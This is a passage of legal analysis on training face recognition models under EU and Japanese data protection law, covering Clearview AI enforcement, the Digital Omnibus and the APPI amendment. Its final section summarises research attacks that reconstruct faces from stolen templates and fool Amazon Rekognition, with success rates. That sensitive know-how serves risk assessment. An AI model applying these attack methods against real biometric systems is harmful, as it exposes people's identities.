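A legitimate interest must be lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. "Helping banks detect forged identity documents" can qualify, but "advancing AI" is too vague. In C-621/22, decided in October 2024, the Court of Justice confirmed that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate.

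**Necessity.** The developer must show that the processing serves the interest and that no less intrusive method would serve it equally well. This test covers the amount of data as well as the method. If photographs of 5,000 paid volunteers would give almost the same accuracy, the Lyon developer will struggle to justify scraping pictures of 50,000 strangers.

The developer weighs its interest against those of the people in the pictures, including what they could reasonably expect. The EDPB considers whether the data were publicly available, what the website's privacy settings were, how the person is connected to the developer, and whether people know their data are online. The fact that a photograph is public does not by itself mean the person should have expected someone to train a model on it.

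Safeguards can tip the balance if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. The opinion's examples include leaving out certain websites, respecting technical signals against scraping, waiting for a period between collection and training, and letting people opt out without giving a reason. Some safeguards are of little use when a model has to learn from faces. Masking every face would protect people well in a dataset of street scenes for self-driving cars, but it would remove the data a face recognition network needs for training.

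In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer association's request to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users. The court accepted legitimate interests as the legal basis, and it found that Article 9 did not prevent Meta from using sensitive data about third parties unless they asked Meta to remove it. The decision was made in summary proceedings and concerned general-purpose AI, so a developer of face recognition cannot rely on it with much confidence.

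### When a model is anonymous

If the finished model contains no personal data, the GDPR does not govern its storage or sale. The EDPB requires a case-by-case assessment of whether a model contains personal data. It rejects the general rule, argued for by some developers, that a model never does because it consists of parameters and not of records about people.

Under Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data: that someone could extract the person's data from the model's parameters, and that someone could obtain it by querying the model, deliberately or by accident. The assessment covers all means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model designed to output data about people in its training set, such as a voice generator built to imitate them, is not anonymous.

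After training, each of the 50,000 rows in a recognition model's temporary last layer lies close to the typical template of one person. A developer who ships the network with that layer attached is in effect shipping a gallery of face templates. Removing the layer takes away the most obvious source of templates, but the rest of the network may still not be anonymous, since researchers have reconstructed recognisable training faces from some models.

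The EDPB expects the developer to keep records of how it chose and filtered the data, what it did to limit memorisation, and how well the model resisted known attacks, including attempts to find out whether a particular person was in the training set. If the records are inadequate, a data protection authority can find that the developer has failed to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted a face from the model.

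### Using a model after unlawful training

A bank may buy a recognition model that the developer trained illegally. Under Opinion 28/2024, whether this affects the bank's own use of the model depends mainly on whether personal data remain in it.

If personal data remain in the model and the developer itself uses it, the authority examines whether training and use are separate purposes and how far the lack of a legal basis for training affects the later use. Legitimate interests are harder to defend as a basis for that use if the training was unlawful.

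If personal data remain in the model and the bank uses it, the bank must check how the developer trained it, in as much depth as the risk requires. The bank should at least ask where the photographs came from and find out whether an authority or court has ruled against the developer. A one-line assurance from the supplier would be weak evidence for a product that scans the public.

If the developer has genuinely anonymised the model, the earlier violation should not affect the model's later use. The bank still needs its own legal basis and Article 9 exception for the faces it scans. The developer remains liable for the training and can still be fined for it after anonymising the model.

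According to the EDPB's opinion, authorities can fine the developer or order it to delete the unlawfully processed part of a dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company that had developed face recognition, to delete algorithms it had built with its users' photographs.

### The decisions against Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, has tested European enforcement more than any other collector of facial data. It copies photographs from public websites, computes a template from each face and sells searches of the resulting database to police forces and other public bodies. The database contained more than 30 billion images when the Dutch data protection authority announced its decision in 2024.

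| Authority | Made public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | January 2021 | Order to delete one complainant's template |
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million, a ban on further collection and a deletion order |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million, with a similar ban and order |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million and a deletion order; €5.2 million more in 2023 for ignoring it |
| Austria | May 2023 | Deletion of one complainant's data, no fine |
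| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million, and up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued |

The four fining authorities agreed that Clearview had no legal basis. The CNIL rejected legitimate interests as a legal basis because people who put a photograph online do not expect a company to feed it into a face search tool for police. The CNIL based its finding of no legal basis on Article 6, while the Italian, Greek and Dutch authorities also found a breach of Article 9. Clearview had also failed to properly inform people or respond to their requests for their data.

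Clearview says the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. The authorities answered that its searches amount to monitoring the behaviour of people there, which is enough for the GDPR to apply under Article 3. In Britain, whose law has the same test, a tribunal overturned a fine of about £7.5 million in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement bodies. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling on jurisdiction in October 2025 and sent the case back.

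The four authorities' penalties add up to €95.7 million, including the extra French amount, but collecting them has proved much harder than imposing them. Clearview has no known assets in the EU to seize. The Dutch authority said it was looking into holding the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025, the Vienna privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in Austria.

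Authorities have had more success acting against Clearview's users than against Clearview itself. In February 2021 the Swedish data protection authority fined the national police 2.5 million kronor because officers had used the service without a proper legal basis. A European company that buys a model or gallery from a supplier beyond the authorities' reach will probably be easier to penalise than the supplier.

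### The AI Act's ban on untargeted scraping

Article 5(1)(e) of the AI Act is a response to services like Clearview's. It bans selling or using AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or security camera footage, and putting such systems into service for that purpose. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for companies, 7 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

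Scraping is untargeted when the tool collects whatever faces it finds, whereas downloading pictures of one missing person is targeted. A tool that searches for thousands of people one after another is harder to classify, because the resulting database may be much like one built by untargeted scraping.

The ban does not clearly cover training sets. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind the courts, exclude collections used only to train or test models, provided nobody identifies the people pictured. They also exclude scraping for a generator of fictional faces. The Lyon developer would therefore argue that it has a training set, not a recognition database.

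Whether a collection of training photographs falls under the exclusion from Article 5 of the AI Act depends on what the developer keeps. A folder of unlabelled face crops fits the exclusion fairly well. If the developer stores names and templates with the photographs, anyone with access can submit a new face and get a name back, so the folder works as a recognition database whatever its official purpose. A collection that falls outside Article 5 must still comply with the GDPR.

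### Withdrawal and erasure after training

When a volunteer withdraws consent to training, the developer must stop using the data and, under Article 17 of the GDPR, normally erase it. Training done before the withdrawal remains lawful under Article 7(3). A person whose photograph the developer scraped on the basis of legitimate interests can object under Article 21, and the developer must then stop using the photograph unless it can show compelling reasons that override that person's interests.

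The developer should be able to delete a person's photographs, labels and stored templates, as well as the person's row in any saved copy of the last layer. It must also tell anyone it gave the data to about the deletion, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Copies are a serious problem with public training sets. In 2019 Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a set of about ten million images of nearly 100,000 people, but other researchers had already downloaded it and kept using it.

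Finding the right person in a training set without names raises the same problems as Ben's request to Kita Mart. Article 11 does not require a controller to keep identifying information just to answer such requests, but the person can provide that information.

What the developer must do to the model depends again on anonymity. If the model is anonymous, it has nothing to erase. If personal data remain, the developer has several options:

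- It can retrain the model without the person's photographs, which is the most reliable method and the most expensive.
- It can divide the training data into parts from the start and train a separate component on each. With 20 equal parts, a deletion request means retraining one component on about a twentieth of the data.
- It can adjust the existing parameters to reduce the person's influence, a technique called machine unlearning, but proving that it has worked is difficult.
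- It can block certain outputs, which limits the harm but leaves the data in the model.

The GDPR does not name any of these methods, and Opinion 28/2024 leaves the choice of remedy to the authority in each case. A developer could reasonably collect erasure requests and handle them in its next scheduled retraining if that comes soon, but it must normally tell each person within a month what it has done. Waiting two years for a new version would be hard to reconcile with the duty to erase data without undue delay.

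ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls the right to object largely theoretical after training, because there is no obvious way to extract one person's contribution. That is too pessimistic about a developer that keeps its dataset and can retrain, but fair for one that has published its model and cannot recall the copies. The practical answer is to offer an opt-out before training begins, which is also one of the safeguards in the EDPB's balancing test.

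### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Commission proposed two changes on AI training in November 2025. Article 88c would state that a controller may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, subject to the balancing test. New Articles 9(2)(k) and 9(5) would add an exception for sensitive data that remains in training sets and models.

Reports about Article 88c seem to contradict each other because the member states removed it in spring and restored it in autumn. Agence Europe (2026) reported in April that a compromise text left it out. The Council Presidency, then held by Cyprus, explained the removal in a note of 11 June (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital)*, 2026). It argued that the safeguards largely repeated existing duties, that the GDPR should stay technology-neutral, and that singling out one legal basis would suggest that the bases are ranked.

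The member states dropped the article but kept most of its message in Recital 33a of the June draft mandate, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). The recital says that AI training "may be regarded as carried out for a legitimate interest", where appropriate and subject to the balancing test. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but cannot create rules.

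Ireland took over the Presidency in July. By September, a leaked text had restored the clause as Article 88bis, according to *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by ETUCE, the European federation of education unions. KIberblick and noyb's *AI* (2026) both confirm that the final October position contains that article.

| | Commission, November 2025 | EDPB and EDPS, February 2026 | Council, June 2026 draft | Council, October 2026 |
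|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interests for AI | Article 88c | Possible already; new article unnecessary | Recital 33a only | Article 88bis |
| Right to object | Unconditional | Wanted strong safeguards | Unconditional right listed as one possible safeguard | Ordinary right under Article 21 |
| Leftover sensitive data | New exception, with a duty to remove what the controller finds | Supported with tighter limits | "Incidental and residual" data only | Narrow exception kept |

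Summaries also differ on how the two EU data protection bodies view Article 88c. Agence Europe describes them as in favour of it if it came with safeguards, while the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* list them as seeing no need to add the legal basis. These accounts are compatible because the bodies could accept the principle but consider a new article unnecessary, given that Opinion 28/2024 already allows developers to rely on legitimate interests.

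The Council's version gives people a weaker right to object than the Commission's. Article 21 as it stands requires people to give grounds relating to their particular situation, whereas the Commission would have let them object without giving a reason. However, KIberblick notes that the Council applies the safeguards and the Article 21 right to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis, which makes its version wider in scope.

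Under the exception for leftover sensitive data, the developer would first have to take measures to keep such data out, for example by filtering them at collection. If it later found some, it would have to erase them. If erasure were technically impossible, it would instead have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The June draft also allowed this alternative where erasure would take "manifestly disproportionate effort", for instance because the developer would have to re-engineer the model.

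Suppose a company trains a model to recognise furniture, and some of its photographs show people praying or lying in hospital beds. The company doesn't need those details, so it could use the exception if it had tried to filter them out. The Lyon developer could not use the exception for its templates, because it needs the faces. Recital 33 of the June draft excludes cases in which sensitive data about a person's image go beyond "incidental or residual existence" and refers the developer to the existing exceptions.

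Neither clause therefore removes the main obstacle for face recognition. Article 88bis would make the Article 6 basis more secure, but a developer whose training falls under Article 9 would still need explicit consent or another existing exception.

The October position also replaces the Commission's change to the definition of personal data with a new Article 25a on pseudonymised data. According to KIberblick, such data would not count as personal for a third party who cannot identify the people behind them, but passing them to someone who can would again count as processing personal data. A developer that buys pseudonymised photographs of faces would find it hard to benefit from the article, because the faces themselves identify people.

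### The arguments over the training clauses

Supporters mainly want the clauses for the legal certainty they would bring. Many developers already rely on legitimate interests, but that legal basis can be challenged, and an explicit article would make it harder for national authorities to reach different conclusions. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), published by the International Center for Law & Economics, recommended adopting both of the Commission's clauses. Aura Salla, one of Parliament's two negotiators, makes an economic case. Ströbele Romero reports that she believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data.

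Critics mainly fear that a clarification will become a presumption that the processing is lawful. The digital rights network EDRi argued in *The Digital Omnibus: A step back from the brink* (2026) that a special rule for AI could suggest that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable. After the October vote, noyb went further and said that processing in the context of AI would automatically be lawful. That overstates the text, since Article 88bis refers to Article 6(1)(f), which contains the balancing test. But noyb has a good point about the safeguards, because the articles that the Council cites would apply even if the new clause did not mention them.

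Some governments object on principle. Latvia argued in written comments (Council of the EU, *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B*, 2026) that an exception for sensitive data in a single technology undermines the GDPR's neutrality and could fragment the law. According to Ströbele Romero, Bulgaria and Estonia raised the same objection to the training clause, and Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real data. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Estonia, Germany and Austria voted against the October position, although Germany's complaints included the cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment.

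Some of the people who would have to apply the rules also oppose them. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services, in which 64 per cent opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first obtaining consent. The sample is small and comes from one sector, but the opposition is notable because the respondents' employers stand to gain from lighter rules.

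### Using sensitive data to correct bias

A developer may need to know people's ethnic origin to find out whether its software treats them equally. Suppose it labels 1,000 people in each of two groups and compares every person with every other in the same group, which gives 499,500 comparisons per group. If the false-match rate is one in 100,000 for the first group and one in 10,000 for the second, the developer can expect about five false matches in the first group and about 50 in the second. Without the labels, it would see only the combined total and could not tell that people in the second group face ten times the risk of a false match.

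Those labels are special category data. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not work, restrict access and reuse, keep the data from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. An amendment to the Act has been in force since July 2026. The Commission's proposal for it moved this rule to a new Article 4a and extended it to other systems and models, so a developer has to check the conditions in the amended Act before relying on the rule.

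The Omnibus would leave this rule in place. The June draft's recitals point developers to the AI Act for bias correction and list removing bias as an interest that can weigh in the developer's favour under the balancing test. Neither provision justifies collecting the original training set. If the Lyon developer scraped its two million photographs unlawfully, using some of them to measure bias would not make the collection lawful.

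## Training a model on faces under Japanese law

A developer in Osaka that copies two million photographs from the web to train a face recognition network can start more easily than the developer in Lyon, who is subject to the GDPR. The APPI does not require a legal basis for training, and it does not list face templates as sensitive data, which it calls "special care-required information". Under current rules, the developer needs consent mainly when it collects such information or obtains personal data from another company.

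The 2026 amendment will lift both consent requirements for "statistical creation", which can include AI development. In return, the developer must publish what it is doing and keep to it, or it can lose what it earns. These rules are in the main part of the amendment, which takes effect by 16 July 2028, so no project can rely on them yet.

### What the present Act requires

Article 17 requires the developer to specify its purpose for using the data, and Article 21 requires it to publish that purpose or notify people of it. For photographs copied from the web, the realistic method is to publish the purpose on the developer's own site.

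It is less clear whether training has to be one of the stated purposes. In its Q&A on the guidelines, the PPC says that a business need not list the production of statistics as a purpose, because statistics are not personal information. A developer can argue that the same applies to training. But the PPC also expects operators of face recognition cameras to disclose that they use face recognition. A developer can easily avoid the dispute by including a sentence such as "We use photographs from public websites to develop face recognition software" in its stated purposes.

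A company that already has the pictures can't avoid it so easily. Kita Mart filmed its customers to prevent shoplifting. If training a model on this footage is a new purpose, Article 18 requires the consent of everyone in it, unless an exception applies. If training is like producing statistics, the shop can go ahead without consent. The amendment does not appear to settle this, because its exceptions for creating statistics cover collecting data and passing them on, not reusing data a company already holds.

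The consent rule for special care-required information in Article 20(2) makes an exception for information published by the person concerned, a public body, a news organisation or one of a few other listed sources. If Ben writes on his own open profile that he has diabetes, a scraper may copy the post. If his cousin captions a photograph "Ben, just diagnosed with diabetes", the exception doesn't apply. A scraper cannot check who wrote every caption, so Uehara describes unintended collection as a legal risk for anyone who builds a training set from the web.

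A developer that obtains personal data from another company usually relies on the exception for contractors. According to Uehara, the prevailing view is that a company can hand over data for AI development without consent only if the development is part of the work it has commissioned. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers a model that the developer also intends to supply to other customers, and the PPC had not taken a clear position.

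In the PPC's view, a finished model's parameters are not personal information as long as they no longer correspond to a particular person, even if the developer produced them from personal information. A recognition network would probably fail this test with its temporary last layer attached, but after removing that layer, the developer has a good argument that the network passes. The EDPB's test for anonymous models is stricter.

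### The 2023 notice to OpenAI

On 1 June 2023 the PPC sent OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, a notice under Article 147 of the Act, which lets the commission give guidance and advice. Policy Research Institute's *The first administrative guidance to generative AI platform* (2023) describes the notice as the first of its kind. The PPC published a summary the next day, along with a general warning about using generative AI.

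As Watanabe summarises it, the notice restated the consent rule for special care-required information and asked the company to:

- take steps to keep such information out of what it collects
- reduce whatever gets through as soon as possible after collection
- delete any that it still finds, or make the people unidentifiable, before turning the material into a training set
- stop collecting from a particular site if the person concerned or the PPC asks, unless it has a good reason not to
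- leave alone any such information that users have typed in after opting out of training, unless it has a good reason not to
- tell people in Japanese why it uses their data

The notice was guidance, not an order, and it mainly concerns special care-required information, so it doesn't cover most facial data. A face recognition developer that followed it exactly would filter out captions about illness and arrests but keep the faces. The request about particular sites would help people more, because someone who found their pictures in a training set could ask the developer not to collect data from the source site again.

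### The five conditions of statistical creation

The amendment does not mention generative AI by name, as Watanabe and colleagues point out, but its drafters clearly had AI development in mind. Article 2(13) of the amended Act defines statistical creation, and Watanabe divides the definition into five conditions:

1. The project uses a large amount of information.
2. It extracts elements of that information and classifies, compares or otherwise analyses them.
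3. It produces information about the tendencies or properties of the whole.
4. What it produces is not information about an individual.
5. It belongs to a type that PPC rules specify as unlikely to harm people's rights and interests.

The definition gives no figure for "large". Watanabe contrasts an analysis of 100,000 people's purchases, which qualifies, with an assessment of one person's creditworthiness, which doesn't.

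Training a network on faces fits the next two conditions well. The network extracts patterns from each picture, and the training algorithm compares the results and adjusts the parameters. The parameters come to reflect tendencies across the whole set, such as which differences between two pictures usually come from lighting and which from the person.

Many cases will depend on whether the output concerns an individual, which it must not. The government told the Diet that statistical creation includes AI development but not scoring individuals or targeting advertisements at them. Watanabe's test is whether the output relates back to a particular person. A general-purpose model can pass this test, but a system that scores individual job applicants generally can't. Within one project, training on a large general dataset can qualify as statistical creation even if later fine-tuning on particular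 people's behaviour does not.

Because of the last condition, developers will not know which activities qualify until the rules are final. In August 2026 the PPC had a draft outline of what the orders and rules must settle, *個人情報の保護に関する法律等の一部を改正する法律 政令・規則等で定める事項の全体像(案)について* (2026). The Diet's committees have given the PPC advice that may be hard to combine. The lower house committee asked the government not to let a narrow interpretation shrink the concept's practical scope. The upper house committee asked it to take full account of the risk that AI models will identify people or infer sensitive facts about them.

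### Collecting and receiving data under Article 30-2

Article 30-2(1) will let a developer collect special care-required information without consent if the information is public when collected, apparently no matter who published it. The cousin's caption about Ben would then no longer require consent. The same sentence copied from a private database would not qualify for this exception. The ban on collecting personal information by deceit or other improper means will still apply.

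Article 30-2(5) will let a business give personal data to a developer without consent, even if the data are not public. The government accepted in the Diet that the data could include unpublished medical histories with names attached. Three opposition groups in the upper house proposed an amendment to exclude special care-required information from the new rules, but the committee rejected it.

| | Collecting published sensitive data | Receiving personal data from another business |
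|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Only statistical creation, or supplying data for it | Only statistical creation by the recipient |
| Publication | The collector names itself and describes the project in advance | Both parties' names and the project, by both parties |
| Written agreement | None for the collection itself | Must state that the parties rely on Article 30-2(5) |
| Use | Only what the published project requires | Only what the published project requires |
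| Passing the data on | Generally banned, except under Article 30-2(5) and other limited exceptions | Generally banned; the recipient can't use Article 30-2(5) again |

The developer must keep its notice public for as long as it handles the data. It must announce any change to the project beforehand, but can report a new company name promptly afterwards.

Uehara asks whether "AI development" would be a sufficient description or whether the developer must also explain what the model does. The developer probably must, because the published description limits how the photographs can be used, and "AI development" would hardly limit anything. If the description were "training software that finds the position of faces in photographs", the developer would have to publish a change before using the same pictures for recognition.

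The recipient must also need the data for its project. If a photo app's database holds portraits, real names and email addresses, a recognition developer needs only the portraits and an arbitrary number for each person. According to Watanabe, the government's position is that a provider breaks the law if it hands over names that are obviously unnecessary and easy to remove. The government decided against requiring every provider to remove names in advance, because that would be a heavy burden where information is scattered through free text or other unstructured files. PPC rules will instead require recipients to have measures for deleting data they turn out not to need.

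According to Uehara, a developer's security duties continue to apply even when the developer has altered the data so much that it is no longer personal information but still concerns an individual. A folder of cropped faces therefore needs protection even if the developer believes nobody could identify the people in it.

A recipient abroad needs a system that meets Japanese standards. The provider must make sure those standards continue to apply and publish information about the arrangement.

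### What a contractor may do with its client's faces

The company that runs Kita Mart's facial matching receives thousands of new pictures every day, which would help it improve its software. At present the Act restrains the company mainly through Kita Mart's duty to supervise its contractors. Article 30-3 will directly ban a contractor from handling the data beyond what the commissioned work requires, with exceptions for legal obligations and for emergencies such as disaster relief.

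Watanabe considers several common practices outside the commissioned work, including improving the contractor's own product, training a general model and combining different clients' data for analysis. A contract clause that permits use "to improve our services" is not a safe basis for these practices.

The amendment will also free some contractors from most of the Act's duties if they only follow instructions, for example by typing up paper forms. Under the PPC's reform policy, the limit on data use and the security duties still apply to them. A contractor that decides for itself to train on its clients' data is unlikely to qualify.

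If the contractor wants the footage for training, Kita Mart could provide it under Article 30-2(5), assuming the project counts as statistical creation. The contractor would then be a third party for that copy of the data, and Kita Mart would no longer have to supervise it as a contractor. But both companies would have to publish the arrangement, and Kita Mart may not want its customers to know that it gives footage of their faces to a software developer.

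Article 30-3 has no transitional provision for existing contracts. A five-year contract signed in 2026 will have to comply from the day the main part takes effect, so companies should review their long contracts first.

### Three projects

The table assumes that the main part of the amendment is in force and that the Cabinet Order on specified biometric personal information includes faces.

| | General face-detection model | Recognition model trained on an app's photographs | Gallery of known customers |
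|---|---|---|---|
| What the project produces | A network that locates faces | A network that computes templates | A template for each named customer |
| Statistical creation? | Very likely, if PPC rules include it | Depends on PPC rules | No |
| Biometric notice under Article 21-2? | No | Unclear | Yes |

A trained face-detection network finds faces without revealing whose they are. Training it doesn't require templates or grouping pictures by person. If PPC rules cover any AI development that uses photographs, they should cover face detection.

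**Recognition.** Hana Camera, a fictional photo app with 80,000 users in Japan, wants to sell two million portraits, grouped by account, to the Osaka developer for ¥40 million. Under current law, Hana Camera needs its users' consent or an exception. The opt-out provision may cover photographs without special care-required information. Under the amendment, the companies would prefer to rely on Article 30-2(5).

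The developer can argue that the trained network contains general information about how faces differ and nothing about any of the 80,000 users. The counterargument is that the product exists to identify people, which makes it very different from a statistical table. The wording of Article 2(13) favours the developer, because it refers to what the analysis produces, not to what customers later do with it. But the PPC decides which activities are unlikely to cause harm, and it could exclude facial recognition from them or attach conditions.

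Watanabe lists linking one person's data across several services as one of the practices that will remain hard to justify under the new rules. The developer avoids this problem if it trains on Hana Camera's own account groups, but not if it also buys pictures from a second app and matches the two sets of accounts to collect more pictures of each person.

The new biometric notice may apply if the templates computed in training are individual identification codes. The Cabinet Order requires a code to be good enough to identify a specific person. A network that starts with random parameters initially produces templates that identify nobody, but its templates are reliable by the end of training. Read literally, the Order could therefore bring the same operation into the biometric category partway through training.

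The same disputes arise here over the developer's purpose and over templates that exist only briefly. The Cabinet Order, the PPC's rules or its guidelines could resolve them.

Until they do, giving an unnecessary notice would do the developer less harm than omitting a required one. Article 21-2 is satisfied if people can easily find the information, so the developer could add the required items to the page it already needs under Article 30-2. Keeping the templates would be a greater burden, because users could then demand that the developer stop using them.

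A department store that keeps a gallery of its best customers' face templates to help staff greet them by name is producing information about individuals, so it cannot use Article 30-2, even if it calls the project AI training. The same is true if it fine-tunes a network to output customers' names directly, without a separate gallery. The store can still build the gallery under the ordinary rules if it gives the biometric notice and has a way to handle requests to stop using the data.

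### The Diet debate on re-identification

Expert witnesses in both houses questioned whether training removes personal information. One objection was that training a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others adapt to particular tasks, does not anonymise the data. Someone might recover training data from the model or use a membership inference attack, which tests whether a particular person's data were in the training set.

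The government replied that creating statistics requires a developer to process the data until the result no longer concerns any individual. It considers the risk of re-identification extremely low because this requirement goes further than the Act's existing rules on pseudonymised and anonymised information. PPC rules will require measures to stop anyone restoring the original data. Restoring them improperly would count as improper acquisition, and using them outside the published project would break the new rules.

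This reply assumes that the model meets the definition, which the witnesses disputed. A legal requirement that a network contain nothing about individuals doesn't ensure that the network meets it. The penalties for restoring data may discourage a company with a reputation to protect, but they will do less to deter someone who has downloaded the model anonymously.

According to Watanabe, the government also accepted that no general technique can prove that a developer has completely removed a person's information from a model. It still decided against prior review and compulsory outside audits, and will rely on guidelines and later investigations. If a developer takes the necessary measures and someone still links the result to an individual, the government does not automatically treat this as a violation. In the EU, the same link could mean that the model contains personal data, however careful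 the developer was.

The government expects privacy-enhancing technologies to provide much of the protection, and Watanabe describes several that came up in the debate. Differential privacy adds random noise so that the result reveals little about any one person, though this usually makes the result somewhat less accurate. Federated learning would let Hana Camera keep the two million portraits on its own computers and send the developer only the changes to the model, but the finished network could still reveal something about the people pictured.

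### The surcharge

The amendment will let the PPC order a business to pay an administrative surcharge (課徴金) based on what it gained from a violation. The PPC's reform policy limits the surcharge to these kinds of conduct:

- giving personal information to someone who is likely to use it for illegal acts or unjust discrimination, or using it at such a person's request
- obtaining personal information by deceit or other improper means and then using it
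- giving personal data to a third party without the consent required by Article 27(1)
- using or passing on data obtained under the statistical creation rules in breach of those rules

The violation must also involve more than 1,000 people and cause more than minor harm to their rights or interests, and the business must have failed to take reasonable care to prevent it. The threshold is based on the number of people, not photographs, so an app that illegally sold 45,000 photographs of 900 users would fall below it.

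Suppose Hana Camera sells its 80,000 users' portraits to another company for ¥40 million without consent. Neither company publishes anything or signs the agreement that Article 30-2(5) requires. If the other conditions are met, the surcharge is ¥40 million. Hana Camera spent ¥10 million preparing the files, but it probably can't deduct this, because the surcharge equals what it received in return for the violation. It would then be ¥10 million worse off than if it had not made the sale.

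If Hana Camera expects, before the sale, a 50 per cent chance of having to pay the surcharge, the sale still brings in an average of ¥20 million, or ¥10 million after costs. A surcharge that only takes back the gain is a weak deterrent unless detection is very likely. Opposition members criticised the amounts as too low and the scope as too narrow. The government called the scheme a "small start" that it would re-examine in the reviews held every three years. The PPC will charge repeat offenders more and reduce the amount for businesses that report themselves.

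The gain is harder to calculate when the company uses the data in a product instead of selling them. If the Osaka developer receives the portraits lawfully under Article 30-2(5) and then sells copies to an advertiser for ¥6 million, the surcharge is ¥6 million. If it uses them to build a face search service, the PPC has to work out how much of the subscription income came from the violation.

Reasonable care will matter most to companies that supply data. A member of the upper house asked about a provider whose customer promised to develop AI within the rules but used the data to build profiles of individuals. The government answered that a provider that had taken reasonable care would probably escape the surcharge, but simply believing the customer would not be enough. Watanabe recommends getting a written description of the project, reserving a right to audit and checking later that the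 customer is doing what both companies published.

The surcharge does not cover failing to give the biometric notice, failing to answer a stop request, using data for an unstated purpose, or collecting special care-required information without consent. It also does not cover poor security under Article 23, even if the whole gallery leaks, or a contractor's breach of Article 30-3 in itself. But a broker that sold templates under the opt-out provision after the new ban could face a surcharge, because without that provision the sale would need consent under Article 27(1).

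The exclusion of security failures from the surcharge drew particularly strong criticism in the upper house, since poor security causes many leaks. The government replied that these failures range from deliberate neglect to carelessness, and that a surcharge based on the money a company had saved on security would be difficult to calculate. The PPC can still issue recommendations and orders in these cases.

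The surcharge will apply only to conduct after the main part of the amendment takes effect, but a company that continues an older scheme after that date can be liable for the later conduct. The surcharge can also apply to companies abroad, but the government admitted that it would be difficult to collect from those with no assets in Japan. European authorities have had the same problem with Clearview.

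## What can be recovered from stolen face templates and trained models

Experiments since 2017 have contradicted the assumption that face templates are anonymous, and they raise similar doubts about some trained models. *DiffMI* (2025), a paper on reconstructing faces, points out that people often make this assumption about templates because nobody can see a face in one. An organisation that loses a gallery of templates needs this evidence to judge how serious the loss is, as does a developer before claiming that a model is anonymous.

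Researchers study three risks. In template reconstruction, an attacker uses a stolen template to produce a usable image of the person's face. In model inversion, an attacker recovers the faces of people in a model's training data. In membership inference, an attacker learns only whether a particular person was in that data.

### From a template back to a face

The attacker in these experiments usually has a stolen template and can submit photographs to the network that produced it. The attacker submits many public photographs and records the template the network returns for each. These pairs are enough to train a second network that reconstructs faces from templates.

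In *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, Mai, Cao and colleagues (2017) reconstructed faces from the templates of FaceNet, a recognition network developed at Google. They tested their method on LFW, a public collection of about 13,000 photographs. According to a comparison in *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026), 95.2 per cent of the reconstructed faces matched the originals at a threshold that wrongly accepts one stranger in 1,000.

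Early reconstructions were blurred. Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, produced sharp portraits by connecting stolen templates to an existing image generator. They tested the method on 1,000 people whose photographs they had not used in training, and counted how often four other recognition systems accepted the portrait as the same person. On average, the systems accepted 83.7 per cent of portraits made from one ordinary recognition network's templates and 77.2 per cent of those made from another's. Rates for individual systems ranged from 58.4 to 99.2 per cent, and the threshold was lenient enough to accept one stranger in 100.

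Success in reconstructing a face depends heavily on knowing which network made the template. *GMoE-FTI* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested older reconstruction methods on templates from networks those methods had not been trained on. Only about 1 per cent of the resulting faces matched, which is no better than the rate for strangers' faces at that threshold. The paper's own method was trained on five kinds of template and reached 35 to 47 per cent on six unfamiliar networks. The rate fell to about 20 per cent when the reconstructions were compared with a different photograph of the same person. The lower figure is the relevant one if a thief tries to use Aiko's office template at a bank that enrolled her from another picture.

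The risk of reconstruction also depends on what the network was trained to do. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) reports that four methods reconstructed faces from the templates of two face recognition networks, and that 67 to 100 per cent of these faces passed verification. The same methods had little success with templates from general image networks, which were not trained to tell people apart. A leak from a photo app that stores only general image templates, for example to find beach pictures, would therefore reveal less about people's faces than a leak from one that stores face templates to group pictures by person.

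### Resemblance and acceptance

A picture can pass a face recognition system as a particular person without looking like them. Amazon's Rekognition service scores the similarity of two faces up to 100, and Amazon recommends a threshold of 99 for law enforcement. Kim and colleagues tested an attack on Rekognition that used artificial faces. The attacker had no stolen template and did not know how the system worked internally, but could see a limited number of its scores. Rekognition accepted 92.8 per cent of the artificial faces at the threshold of 99, although they looked unlike the people they matched. Some scored higher than a second genuine photograph of the same person.

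This can happen because the system compares templates. Many pictures produce nearly the same template, and only some of them look like the person to a human. With a generator that makes more detailed faces, the acceptance rate at the same threshold fell to 53.9 per cent.

The two kinds of success cause different harm. A picture that a system accepts may be used to open an account or find a name through a face search, even if it would not fool a person. A strict system might reject a picture that resembles the person, but the picture could still expose them to people they know or be used to make a fake video.

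### Recovering training faces from a model

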